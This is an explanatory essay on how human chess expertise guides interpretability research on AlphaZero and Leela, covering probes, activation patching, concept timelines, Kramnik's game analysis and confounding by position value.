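# Human Chess and Go Expertise as a Source of Hypotheses about Game-Playing Networks

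## How players think, how game networks work, and how hypotheses are tested

Chess and Go are board games with no hidden information. Over centuries of study, strong players have developed a large vocabulary for describing positions and methods for working out what will happen next. Programs built around neural networks now beat the best humans at both games, though nobody taught them that vocabulary. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a later chess engine of the same kind. These networks compute with a great many numbers, none of which carries a label such as "weak pawn". Researchers who want to understand the computation therefore take an idea that strong players use, guess that something inside the network corresponds to it, and test the guess.

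*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses one puzzle as its running example. It is White's turn, and the only winning move puts a knight on g6, where a pawn can take it. An expert might describe the position by saying that Black's king is unsafe. The expert might also calculate that if the knight goes to g6, Black must take it with the pawn, and then White's rook goes to h4 with mate. The description is true of the current board and can be given without a particular move in mind, while the calculation is about future positions, and each step depends on the one before.

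Chess players call the knight move a sacrifice because it gives up material (pieces or pawns) for something worth more, in this case a win. It is also a forcing move, one that leaves the opponent very few acceptable replies, as checks, captures and direct threats usually do. A quiet move is not a check, capture or direct threat, and it can be harder to find because the opponent has many possible replies. Tactical play depends on exact sequences of moves, while positional play aims at slower advantages, such as a safer king or a stronger pawn structure, which may take twenty moves to matter. A "move" here is always one turn by one player, so the knight move is the 1st move of the line, the pawn capture the 2nd and the rook move the 3rd.

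### Recognition and calculation in human players

Chess grandmasters can choose better moves than weaker players without calculating much further ahead. *Thought and Choice in Chess* (de Groot, 1978) describes experiments from 1938 to 1943 in which the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed players an unfamiliar position from a real game and asked them to think aloud until they chose a move. On one position, he compared five grandmasters with five experts, who were strong players but well below grandmaster level. The longest line each player calculated averaged 6.8 moves for the grandmasters and 6.6 for the experts. The grandmasters mentioned 35 possible moves on average, and the experts 31. In de Groot's judgement, four of the five grandmasters would almost certainly have won the game from there, while all five experts missed the chance.

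De Groot concluded that the difference arises earlier, in what a player sees. He showed four players positions for between 2 and 15 seconds and asked them to reproduce them. The former world champion Max Euwe and de Groot himself each scored 93% of the available points, a strong club player 68% and a weaker one 51%. Each class of player was represented by only one person, and de Groot was one of his own subjects, so the percentages are weak evidence on their own. The players' comments are more informative. After five seconds with one position, Euwe spoke of the pieces crowded around Black's king as a unit, "that entire cramped King's position as one whole". He had also already noticed a move worth considering, which was the only winning move.

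*Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) added random positions as a control. Chase and Simon first gave a master, a good club player and a beginner five seconds to look at middle-game positions with about 25 pieces. The master put about 16 pieces back correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master's advantage vanished, so better general memory could not explain it. Chase and Simon proposed that masters store familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks. They counted pieces that a player set down less than two seconds apart as one chunk. More than three quarters of the master's chunks were pawn chains, castled kings with their defenders, or clusters of pieces of one colour. A 1996 meta-analysis by Simon and Fernand Gobet, summarised in the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo*, found that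 experts do have a slight but robust advantage on random boards.

Later evidence on de Groot's depth result is more mixed. Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, gave the same position to 48 Swiss players and found that average depth rose with strength, from 2.9 moves in the weakest group to 5.0 among the masters, although the length of the deepest line did not differ reliably. Players' ratings accounted for 29% of the variation in the quality of the chosen move, and still for 18% after Gobet controlled for depth and amount of search, so search explained only part of stronger players' advantage. He also suspected that the position was too easy to make masters calculate. When Campitelli and Gobet chose complex positions instead, skill had a strong effect on depth, and strong masters sometimes searched ten times as much as the players in earlier studies. Connors, Burns and Campitelli,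 in *Expertise in complex decision making*, repeated de Groot's procedure with modern grandmasters, who searched faster than weaker players, but the study supported his overall conclusions. The most likely interpretation is that strong players calculate a great deal when a position demands it and otherwise rely on recognition.

Recognition and calculation are also hard to separate within a single player. Gobet argues in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* that players use recognition while they calculate. In each imagined position, familiar patterns suggest the next move and indicate when it is safe to stop. He was replying to Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst, who had counted grandmasters' blunders and found 5.02 per thousand moves in slow games and 6.85 in rapid games, where players had roughly a sixth of the thinking time. They took the increase as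 evidence that search is important. Gobet thought it was remarkably small given how much less time the players had. These figures cannot resolve the disagreement without a prediction of how large the increase should have been.

Each ability suggests something different to look for in a network. Recognition suggests that the network represents a concept, so that some quantity in its internal numbers tracks king safety, for example, from one position to the next. Calculation suggests that the network carries out a procedure with intermediate results. It would have to compute something about the rook move two turns later before choosing the knight move. In both humans and networks, a strong move alone doesn't show which ability produced it. A grandmaster may play the knight to g6 after calculating the mate, or because they have seen a hundred similar attacks.

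### The network and the search around it

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes the system in full. The input is a stack of 8-by-8 grids. For the current position, twelve grids mark where each side's kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns stand, with a 1 on an occupied square and a 0 elsewhere. Others record repetitions, castling rights, whose turn it is and the move counters. With the seven preceding positions included, the stack has 119 grids, always oriented towards the player to move.

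Twenty layers then transform this input one after another. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, adds a correction computed from them, and sets any negative result to zero. A layer's outputs are called its activations, and AlphaZero has 256 of them for every square, or 16,384 per layer. After the last layer, the network splits into two small output parts. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, and the value network predicts the result of the game from the current position. Both parts share all twenty layers, so both could use an idea such as king safety.

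A separate program, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), uses the network to search ahead. Each simulation follows a line of moves that the policy rates highly or that has turned out well so far, and the network evaluates the new position at the end of it. MCTS uses that evaluation to choose which line to try next. In training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations before each move and is most likely to play the move that the search visited most.

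Training uses no human games and starts from a network with random parameters. The system plays against itself, with the search choosing the moves, and stores the games. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to bring the policy closer to the search's move probabilities and the value closer to the game's actual result. The search improves on the network's first guess, the network learns to make that better guess without searching, and the next search starts from there. Every 1,000 steps, a newer copy of the network takes over the self-play. The run that McGrath and colleagues examined lasted a million steps.

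This loop is one reason to suspect that a network might calculate, because the network has to predict in a single pass what the search took hundreds of evaluations to find. Some internal form of look-ahead would help with that, but so would a large store of patterns.

These studies switch off the search and examine the network alone. Programmers wrote MCTS to look ahead, so finding calculation in the complete engine would be no discovery. Jenner and colleagues wanted to know which algorithms emerge within the network itself. McGrath and colleagues wanted to study the "intuitive" side of chess and left the deep calculations of the search for later. The findings therefore apply to the network and not to the engine at full strength. But the network's play without search still leaves much to explain. A bot that used only Leela's policy network reached ratings above 2600 in fast games on Lichess,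 which is below the best humans and far above most amateurs.

The two networks pass information across the board in different ways. AlphaZero's is convolutional, which means it slides three-by-three filters over the grid, so the numbers at a square depend on those at the neighbouring squares one step earlier. Each layer after the first applies two such filters in succession, so information travels at most two squares per layer. Information about a rook on d4 needs two of these layers to reach h4, four squares away.

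Leela, in the version that Jenner and colleagues studied, is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It processes the 64 squares of the board as a language model processes the words of a sentence. Every square has its own list of 768 activations, and each of the 15 layers has 24 attention heads, which let a square draw information from any other square. A head computes a weight for each pair of squares, and a researcher can read or change that weight. AlphaZero's activations also keep the layout of the board, but Leela's attention weights add an explicit link between one square and another. Leela's final score for a move depends only on the activations at the square the piece leaves and at its target square, where it lands. It is therefore reasonable to guess that earlier layers also store information about a future move at that move's squares.

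### Reading and altering activations

To test whether a network represents a concept, one first has to pin the concept down. McGrath and colleagues treat it as any function that takes a position and returns a number. The function might return 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise, or it might return the king-safety score from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. A probe is a small model that tries to recover this number from the activations. In its simplest form it is

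g(z) = w · z + b,

where z is the list of activations at one layer, w holds a weight for each of them and b is a constant. The researcher fits w and b on one set of positions and checks the predictions on another, for example by predicting Stockfish's king-safety score from layer 10 in positions that played no part in the fitting.

The usual measure of success for a graded concept is r-squared,

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

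where c is the true score in each test position, g the probe's prediction and c̄ the average score. A perfect probe reaches 1, and one that guesses the average every time gets 0. An r² of 0.75 for king safety would mean that the probe's squared errors add up to a quarter of what constant guessing would produce. The figure needs a baseline, because a probe may do just as well on the raw board, in which case the layers have contributed nothing. And even a high score shows only a correlation. The information is there in a form that is easy to read, but the network may make no use of it when it picks a move.

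Researchers test whether a network uses a piece of information by altering the network and observing how its output changes. They report the effect in log odds, log(p/(1 − p)) for a move of probability p, because large changes in log odds can look small as raw probabilities near 100%. If the probability of a knight move drops from 99.9% to 99%, its log odds fall by 2.3, about the same as for a drop from 50% to 9%.

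Activation patching requires a corrupted position, a copy of the original with one small change that makes the best move bad. In the puzzle, an extra pawn on h6 would work because it would block the rook's path to the king. The researcher runs the network on both positions, then runs it on the original again with some activations replaced by their values from the corrupted run. The researcher can replace a single activation or all the activations on one square at one layer. If replacing those on h4 makes the network much less likely to choose the knight move, the network was relying on something stored at h4.

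Ablation is a blunter method that sets part of the computation to zero, such as the attention weight through which g6 draws on h4. The researcher then checks whether the network still picks the knight move. Zeroing almost any part can do some general damage, so the result means little unless ablating comparable parts elsewhere has a smaller effect.

A causal hypothesis matches a variable that a human can name to a particular part of the network and predicts what altering that part will do. In the puzzle, the variable is the target square of the 3rd move, and the proposed part is the set of activations on h4 in the middle layers. Patching them should sharply reduce the log odds of the 1st move, even though the knight never lands on h4, and patching a square that plays no role in the line should have little effect. Concepts can be tested the same way. If some direction in AlphaZero's activations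 represents the safety of the player's own king, pushing the activations towards "unsafe" should lower the predicted result of the game. If the prediction does not change, the probe has found information that the value network does not use, even if the probe's r² is high.

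## Searching AlphaZero for human chess concepts

McGrath and colleagues published one of the first studies of chess concepts inside a neural network, first as a preprint in November 2021 and then in revised form in *PNAS* a year later. Most of the team worked at DeepMind and Google Brain, and it included Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007. They wanted to know whether AlphaZero had come to represent chess in anything like human terms, and if so, when in training and in which layers.

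AlphaZero is useful for testing whether a network can develop human chess concepts on its own, because its training used no human games. Earlier researchers had found human concepts in image classifiers and language models, but those networks learned from human labels and text, and may have absorbed the distinctions already in them. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) points out that AlphaZero removes this complication. If a concept like king safety appears in its activations, the network must have learned it by playing.

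Other researchers have since used similar methods on other chess networks. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) applies sparse concept probes to a transformer with 270 million parameters, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) follows Stockfish's evaluation terms through the layers of Leela.

### Turning chess knowledge into functions

A probe needs a number to predict, so someone has to turn each concept into a formula. Chess programmers had already done much of this work. Stockfish 8 scores a position with a hand-written evaluation function that combines separate terms for material, mobility (how freely the pieces can move), king safety, threats, space, passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop) and imbalance (a correction for particular combinations of pieces). In *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, the chess journalist Doggers gives a total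 score of 0.25 as an example of a slight advantage for White and −1.48 as an example of a big one for Black.

McGrath and colleagues took 93 functions from Stockfish. There are more functions than terms in the list because most terms have separate versions for each side and for the middlegame and endgame. They wrote another 116 functions themselves, mostly for more specific features. Some of these test whether the player to move is in check, can capture the enemy queen, or has a pawn pinned to the king, so that moving the pawn would expose the king to attack. Others detect forks, in which one piece attacks two at once, or describe the pawn structure.

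The researchers chose Stockfish 8, already an old version by 2021, so that their results could be compared with those in *Game Changer* (2019), where Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan had compared its play with AlphaZero's. More recent versions of Stockfish evaluate positions with a neural network, which has no labelled terms to borrow. The choice affects what the results mean, because "king safety" in this study is one programming team's formula, and a grandmaster might disagree with it in many positions. If a probe fails to recover the formula, AlphaZero may lack the concept or may have a better version of it.

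The researchers drew 100,000 games at random from the ChessBase archive of human play, computed the concepts and activations for every position, and removed duplicates. They used these games only to examine the network. For each graded concept, they fitted the probe on 100,000 positions, validated it on 30,000 more, and tested it on another 30,000. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positions with and without the feature. Otherwise a probe for something rare, such as check, could be right most of the time by always answering no. This balancing left fewer examples for the rarer concepts, but always at least 50,363 for training.

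The probe is the linear one already described, with a weight for each of the 16,384 activations in a layer. With so many weights, an ordinary fit could latch on to accidents of the sample. The researchers therefore added a penalty on the size of the weights, and chose the weights w that minimise

average of (g(z_d) − c(z_0))² + λ Σ|w_i|,

where z_0 is the input position, c(z_0) the true value of the concept, z_d the activations at layer d and g(z_d) the probe's prediction. The penalty pushes many of the weights to exactly zero, which is why such a probe is called sparse. The constant λ sets how strong the penalty is, and the researchers picked it by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that predicts best on positions outside the fit. For yes-or-no concepts, they passed the weighted sum through a logistic function, which turns any number into one between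 0 and 1, and rescaled the accuracy so that coin-flipping scores zero.

### What, when and where

McGrath and colleagues fitted a separate probe for every concept at every layer of a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different points in training. For each concept, they plotted the probe's score against layer and training step. They called these what-when-where plots because each one shows what concept the probe can detect, when in training it becomes detectable, and where in the network.

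Two edges of each plot serve as controls. At layer 0, the probe reads the raw input, where some concepts are already easy to read. For example, to find the difference in pawns, a probe only has to add up the ones in one grid and subtract those in another. At training step 0, the probe reads a network with random weights, which mixes the input in thousands of arbitrary ways and might make a concept easier to read by chance. In a third control, the researchers gave the probe random labels to predict, and it scored zero everywhere.

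The network's layers cannot add information about the position, because each layer's activations depend only on the input. The layers can only put information that was already on the board, such as how safe the king is, into a more convenient form. McGrath and colleagues therefore read an increase in r² as a measure of how much more information has become available to an observer who can only take weighted sums of the activations.

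In many of the plots, scores were low on the raw board and in the random network, and often stayed low in every layer for about the first 32,000 of the million training steps. After that, they climbed steeply through the early layers and levelled off, typically around layer 10. For Stockfish's total score, r² rose above 0.75, meaning that a weighted sum of AlphaZero's activations accounted for more than three quarters of the variation in this hand-designed score.

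Information can travel two squares per layer, so four or five layers are enough to connect opposite edges of the board. The scores keep improving after that, which suggests that the network is combining information as well as moving it around. The researchers attribute the later plateau to layers that either select the move or compute features missing from their list of concepts.

Some concepts become easier to read from AlphaZero's activations and then harder, either across layers or over training. Probes can read Stockfish's imbalance term in early layers but not in the last of the twenty layers. Its material score becomes harder to read from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. AlphaZero's activations match the threats term more and more closely early in training, then less closely as the network gets stronger. Information tends to persist from layer to layer unless a later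 layer overwrites it or mixes it with something else. The probe scores are compatible with two explanations for the fading. AlphaZero may have moved to a different assessment from Stockfish's, which would fit Sadler and Regan's observation that the two engines treat material imbalances differently. Or the network may have already used the quantity and no longer keep it separate.

For some concepts, the probes failed at every layer and checkpoint. These failures are weaker evidence than the successes, because a network can hold information in a form that no weighted sum of activations can extract, for example if it depends on whether two activations are high at the same time.

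### Signs of looking one move ahead

The mate-threat function returns 1 if the opponent could checkmate the player to move in a single move. One could calculate this by checking whether the king could escape after each of the opponent's possible moves. McGrath and colleagues found that the probe's accuracy for this concept kept rising through the whole network, whereas accuracy usually levels off halfway. They inferred that the later layers process threats further, and that the network "arguably" encodes some one-step planning.

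That inference goes a little beyond the data. Many mates in one follow familiar patterns, such as a protected queen next to the king, and a strong player often sees them without going through the moves. A network that matched the board against many such patterns could also improve from layer to layer. The result shows that AlphaZero represents a fact about the opponent's next move, but not that it computes this fact by considering the move.

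The probe's mistakes provide a second and more surprising piece of evidence. McGrath and colleagues took the probe for Stockfish's total score at layer 10 of the fully trained network, where it was most accurate, and looked at its errors above the 99.95th percentile, about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of these, the probe's score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange. This was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint the researchers tried, so they had not searched for a striking example.

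Suppose that Black's queen has just captured White's queen and that White can recapture. On a simple piece count, White is a queen down, and Stockfish's evaluation function returns a large advantage for Black, even though the queens will be level after White's next move. The researchers had fitted the probe to reproduce Stockfish's score from AlphaZero's activations, but here it produced a score much better for White. The activations apparently already reflect that Black is about to lose its queen. Such positions are rare, because most games have at most one exchange of queens, so 12 out of 12 is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

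McGrath and colleagues explain the errors by how the two engines divide the work between search and evaluation. Stockfish searches deeper when it reaches a position in the middle of an exchange, continuing until the captures are over, so its evaluation function doesn't need to anticipate a recapture. AlphaZero's search has no such rule and may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the coming recapture into account to judge the position well. Training also encourages this, because the value network learns to predict the final result, and being a queen down matters much less to that result if the player is about to win a queen back.

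The probe's apparent error is therefore closer to a limitation of the label. Stockfish's evaluation function was not meant to be used alone, and in these positions AlphaZero's network gives the more sensible evaluation. However, the look-ahead involved is again very short. An attack on the enemy queen is visible on the current board, so a network could learn to discount an attacked queen without representing any sequence of moves.

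### From concepts to AlphaZero's evaluation

To find out which concepts matter to AlphaZero's judgement of a position, McGrath and colleagues left the activations out and tried to predict the output of the value network, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, from human concepts alone. The model was

v̂ = tanh(w · c + b),

where c is a list of concept values, w their weights and b a constant. The tanh function squeezes any number into the range between −1 and +1, and AlphaZero's own value network ends with the same function.

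In the first version, c contained only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Dividing each weight by the weight for a pawn gives each piece's implied value in AlphaZero. Beginners learn that a queen is worth nine pawns, a rook five, and a bishop or knight three. AlphaZero's values came close to these after 128,000 training steps in three training runs with different random starting points. Nobody gave the network these values, and they are not part of the rules of chess.

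The second version used six of Stockfish's broader terms: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. The researchers divided each by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. At the start of training, no weight differed reliably from zero. The weights for material and space first did at 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility followed only after 8,000 steps and did not grow much until 32,000, about when the probes' scores for many concepts also rose sharply. Imbalance received a small weight at 32,000 steps that soon fell to almost zero, which fits with the probes' failure to find it in the last layer.

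Doggers describes how the weight of material in AlphaZero's evaluation rose, reached a plateau and then declined during training, while mobility and king safety became more important. Human players develop in a similar way, first counting pieces and later learning when to sacrifice them.

The regression weights describe how AlphaZero's evaluations correspond to human concepts, but the network could compute those evaluations in a different way. The concepts also tend to be correlated, because the winning side usually has more material, more active pieces and a safer king, so a regression cannot cleanly separate their contributions.

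### Kramnik's reading of the games

Kramnik used his knowledge of chess to study the same question. The researchers had checkpoints from a single training run play three matches: 16,000 training steps against 32,000, 32,000 against 64,000, and 64,000 against 128,000. Before seeing any of the study's other results, Kramnik analysed games from these matches and wrote down how the stronger version differed from the weaker one.

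The first match was the most one-sided, and the 32,000-step version won all 100 games. Kramnik thought that the earlier version valued the pieces only crudely, entered bad exchanges and lost material. The later version valued material soundly and exploited these mistakes.

The 64,000-step version beat the 32,000-step version by 79 wins to 1, with 20 draws. Kramnik thought they differed mainly in king safety when the two sides had different material. The weaker version underestimated its opponent's attacks and long-term sacrifices, and overestimated its own. He also thought the stronger version was somewhat better at everything.

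According to the published figures, the 128,000-step version won 52 games, drew 20 and lost 8 in the last match. These results account for only 80 of the planned 100 games. King safety was again the main theme. In Kramnik's view, the later version evaluated much more accurately which attacks would succeed. It sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended accurately and won with the extra material. He saw less difference in positional play and the endgame.

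Kramnik's account broadly agrees with the value regression that material comes first and king safety matters more from about 32,000 steps on. This agreement is some evidence for the sequence because the two methods have little in common. The regression fits weights to 100,000 positions, while Kramnik used his judgement as a world champion of how games were won and lost. But he was the only judge, and people usually learn chess in the sequence he described, so a chess teacher might have predicted it without looking at any games.

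Kramnik also had the impression that AlphaZero acquires tactical skill before positional skill. McGrath and colleagues played further matches between versions to follow this up, starting from two sets of openings. The tactical set included the Najdorf and the King's Indian, which tend to lead to sharp play with attacks on both sides. The positional set included the Berlin defence and the Queen's Gambit Declined, where slower advantages usually matter more. If tactical skill comes first, the gap between an earlier and a later version should depend on the type of opening and change over the course of training. Doggers reports that the results circumstantially supported Kramnik's idea, and that the researchers wanted more work before drawing conclusions.

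Openings are a rough way to separate tactical from positional skill. A Berlin Defence can turn tactical after twenty moves, and a version of AlphaZero that calculates badly will lose quiet positions too. Kramnik also found that the improvement between 64,000 and 128,000 training steps was mostly in attack and defence. If tactics do come first, much of AlphaZero's positional improvement must therefore have come later in training than any of the games he examined.

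### Openings and the history of chess

The researchers could use openings to compare AlphaZero's development with that of human chess, because databases contain human games from more than five centuries. Nenad Tomašev, a co-author, told Doggers that he wanted to know whether chess theory has a natural order of development. Training AlphaZero again from the beginning can help answer that question in a way that the single course of human history can't.

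McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of first moves by their entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each move. White has 20 possible first moves, and if all are equally likely, H is 4.32 bits. This is where AlphaZero's policy network begins. After a million training steps the average across runs was 2.86 bits, equivalent to choosing evenly among about seven moves. Human players went the other way. Between 1400 and 1800 they nearly always began by moving the king's pawn to e4, and the entropy was only 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century, top players had taken up several alternatives and it had reached 1.87 bits, or between three and four equally likely moves.

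The human and AlphaZero figures measure slightly different things. The human figure describes a population of fairly expert players, who have their own habits and are influenced by fashion. AlphaZero's figure is the distribution of a single network, and it includes the network's time as a complete beginner, which old game collections leave out for humans. McGrath and colleagues note this and leave open why the figures differ. They also warn against reading much into AlphaZero's eventual preference for moving the queen's pawn to d4, because self-play consists of quick games with added randomness.

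AlphaZero acquired most of its opening knowledge within a short period of training. For the first 25,000 steps, it gave the possible first moves nearly equal probability, and then it quickly came to favour the two classical ones, e4 and d4. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the combined probability of Black's four most popular replies to e4 rose from 20%, their share if all 20 replies are equally likely, to 80%. After pawns to e4 and e5, the network briefly favoured moving White's queen's pawn to d4, then switched to moving the knight to f3, the usual human choice.

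This is roughly when many concepts become readable and when material and mobility gain weight in AlphaZero's evaluations. The researchers suggest that the network needs those concepts before it can recognise a good opening. The timing fits, but almost everything about AlphaZero was improving then (the 32,000-step version beat the 16,000-step version 100 to 0), so the concepts and the ability to recognise good openings could have appeared together without one depending on the other.

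Different training runs can also end up with different openings. The researchers looked at the Ruy Lopez, in which White's bishop goes to b5 on White's third turn and attacks a knight. Black's two main replies are the knight to f6, known as the Berlin defence, and the pawn to a6. For a long time, theory considered the Berlin slightly worse. Its reputation changed after Kramnik used it successfully in his 2000 world championship match against Garry Kasparov, and many players now regard the two moves as equally good. Four runs of AlphaZero, each a million steps long, gave these probabilities:

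| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 (Berlin) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| Bishop to c5 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Each network strongly prefers one of two moves that experts consider about equal, and the random starting point of training determines which. Self-play probably magnifies small differences, because a network that slightly favours the Berlin plays more Berlin games and learns to handle them better. Piece values came out much the same in every run, so a researcher using human knowledge as a guide can reasonably expect to find them in a new network. A finding about a particular opening in one network may not hold for another.

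### Looking for structure without human labels

Every probe depends on a concept that someone has already written down. In *Linkpost Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, an early reader on the forum LessWrong welcomed the study but worried that the approach would be hard to extend to fuzzier fields, where nobody can program the concepts reliably. Even in chess, the 209 functions reveal little about what the second half of the network does, because most of the probes' scores stop improving halfway through.

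McGrath and colleagues therefore tried two methods that start from the activations and leave the interpretation for afterwards. The main one, non-negative matrix factorisation, exploits the fact that AlphaZero's activations are never negative. One can stack the 256 activations on each square, for many squares and positions, into a large table Z and look for two smaller tables, also without negative numbers, whose product comes close to it:

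Z ≈ A F.

Each row of F is a factor, a pattern of activations that often occur together. The entries of A record how strongly each factor is present on each square. Because neither matrix has negative entries, factors cannot cancel each other out, which tends to produce separate, recognisable parts. A researcher can colour the squares of a board by one factor's strength and try to work out what that factor responds to.

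Some of the factors made sense to a chess player. A few marked threats from the opponent's pieces, and others marked good candidate moves for the player to move. McGrath told ChessBase that the meaning of a factor was sometimes unclear at first and emerged "with a bit of thought". The method's weak point is that the explanation comes after looking at examples, and a person who has studied a dozen coloured boards can find a plausible explanation for many patterns. To test it, researchers would have to write it as a function and check it on new positions. That would be a return to probing, in which the researcher commits to a definition first and can then find it wrong on the test positions.

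The second method measures the covariance between activations and inputs. For an activation z and an input x, such as the presence of a white rook on d4, this is

cov(z, x) = average of (z − z̄)(x − x̄),

where z̄ and x̄ are the averages over many positions. A positive result means that the activation tends to be higher when the rook is there. Repeating the calculation for every piece and square gives a map of what usually accompanies a high activation. The method is simple and needs no concept functions, but it considers one input at a time. If an activation responds only when a rook and a king share an open file, the map may show a weak link to rooks and a weak link to kings and miss the condition that matters. It can also pick up bystanders. A castled king normally has pawns in front of it, so an activation that depends only on the king will seem to depend on the pawns too.

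Most of the factors in AlphaZero's later layers remain unexplained. Kramnik told Doggers that AlphaZero seemed to find meaning in patterns that make little sense to humans, and that human players might be missing something important. A later paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, describes an attempt to find such patterns and teach them to grandmasters.

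## When a chess concept cannot be told apart from who is winning

A player with an exposed king is usually losing, as is a player who is a rook down or faces several threats. Many concepts researchers look for in chess networks therefore correlate with the position value, which measures how good a position is for the player to move. A value network learns to predict the result of the game, so its later layers must encode something close to this value. A probe for king safety may then succeed by detecting who is winning, even if the network doesn't represent king safety separately.

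McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes cannot distinguish a concept from something correlated with it. Testing on new positions doesn't help, because exposed kings are correlated with losing in those positions too.

A chess concept can correlate strongly with who is winning. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) took 200,000 positions from online games. The player to move was ahead by the equivalent of 1.25 to 2.5 pawns in half of them and behind by as much in the other half. That player had more material in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. Based on these figures, a probe on a layer that encoded only whether the player was winning or losing could detect a material lead with about 81% accuracy on a balanced test set, where guessing would get 50%. The figure for ordinary games would differ, because Press and Golubev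 left out level positions.

### How well a probe can do on value alone

For a graded concept, the score that value alone can produce follows from the definition of r². Suppose that a layer's activations depend on the position value v and on nothing else, and that they rise or fall in proportion to it. Whatever weights the probe gives them, its prediction has the form

g = a·v + b.

The values of a and b that minimise the average squared error are

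a = cov(c, v) / var(v) and b = c̄ − a·v̄,

where c is the true score for the concept and bars mark averages. The average squared error that remains is

var(c) · (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the concept and the position value. Dividing by var(c) and subtracting from 1 gives

r² = ρ².

Suppose a layer encodes value but nothing about kings, and a king-safety score correlates with value at 0.8. A probe for king safety on this layer would reach an r² of 0.64. It could do slightly better if some activations varied nonlinearly with value, for example by responding only when the game is nearly decided.

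Position value, like Stockfish's total score in AlphaZero, becomes easier for a probe to predict with more training and in deeper layers. If a probe could detect a concept only through its correlation with value, r² for that concept would rise in the same way, so the rise cannot by itself show that the network has learned the concept.

### Holding value fixed

One remedy is to regress value out of both sides. The researcher predicts the concept from v with a straight line and keeps the errors, does the same for every activation, and then fits the probe to what is left. In the value-only layer nothing is left of the activations, and r² falls from 0.64 to 0. A layer that holds both value and the concept exactly would still score 1. For a layer from which value can be read, the new score is

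(R² − ρ²) / (1 − ρ²),

where R² is the ordinary probe's score. If that was 0.75 in the illustration, the new score is 0.11/0.36, or about 0.31. The layer accounts for roughly a third of the variation in king safety that value does not explain, which is a much weaker result than 0.75 suggests.

The researcher needs to remove value from both the activations and the concept. If they removed it only from the activations, even a perfect layer could score at most 1 − ρ², or 0.36.

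The other way to hold value fixed is to use only positions with similar values, such as those an engine scores between 0.2 and 0.3 pawns. Value hardly varies within this band, so the value-only layer again scores close to 0. King safety also varies less there, so a layer that encodes it with some noise will get a lower r² than on the full set, even though its activations are the same.

Both methods require choosing whose evaluation to hold fixed. The network's own value output is the natural choice, since its layers are likely to contain that value. Stockfish's score differs from it in the middle of a queen exchange, so matching positions on Stockfish's score would not fully control for the network's value.

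A more serious difficulty is that an unsafe king is one of the reasons a position is bad. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that removing the correlation between a network's predictions and a confounding variable changes the target itself, from the full direct effect of the input to the part that is unrelated to the confounder. In chess, the adjusted probe measures only the part of king safety that doesn't vary with value, so its score could drop sharply even if the network represents king safety well.

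Matching positions on value can also create correlations between concepts. If two positions are equally good for a player but the player's king is exposed in one of them, the player probably has something in return there, such as an extra knight. Suppose, again for illustration, that value is the sum of king safety, material and everything else, which are independent and equally variable. King safety and material are then uncorrelated across all positions, but have a correlation of −0.5 among positions of equal value. Among those positions, a king-safety probe could reach an r² of 0.25 on a layer that held only value and material. The researcher would have to match on material as well, and then perhaps on mobility.

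Adding more controls reduces a spurious correlation only slowly. *Correlated Confounding Variables Are Not Easily Controlled for in Large Survey Research* (2025) models a population whose features all correlate with one another although none causes any other. An investigator tests for a direct influence between two features, using regression to control for up to eight others. In a linear version of this model, controlling for n features reduces a correlation r to r/(1 + nr). A correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.33 with one control and is still 0.1 with eight.

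### Concepts that contain a judgement

Some of Stockfish's terms cause a separate problem because they combine facts with opinions about how much those facts matter. For example, the threats term counts attacks on pieces and multiplies each kind by a weight that programmers chose to make the total a good guide to who is winning. In contrast, anyone can check whether an open file is contested by looking at the board.

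A low score for threats may therefore mean that the network does not represent the attacks, or only that it weighs them differently. A high score is ambiguous too, because a layer that encodes only who is winning may match some of the weighting.

McGrath and colleagues also probed for simpler facts. Their probes did fairly poorly on threats overall, but well on whether the player to move can capture the enemy queen and whether the opponent threatens mate. AlphaZero's activations evidently contain information about particular threats, so it may differ from Stockfish in how it weights them. The researchers also mention a technical reason why a probe might do poorly. A network may mark a capturable queen on whichever square it stands, while a sparse probe may keep only the squares where this happens most often and miss the information about the rest.

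Splitting a term into facts does not remove its correlation with value, since a player who can take a queen is usually winning. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* measures, without a probe, how much each of Stockfish's terms would change on average if one played the moves that each layer of Leela favours. This ties the terms to the network's choices, but a layer that favours better moves will tend to improve several terms at once.

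### Concepts that the rules tie together

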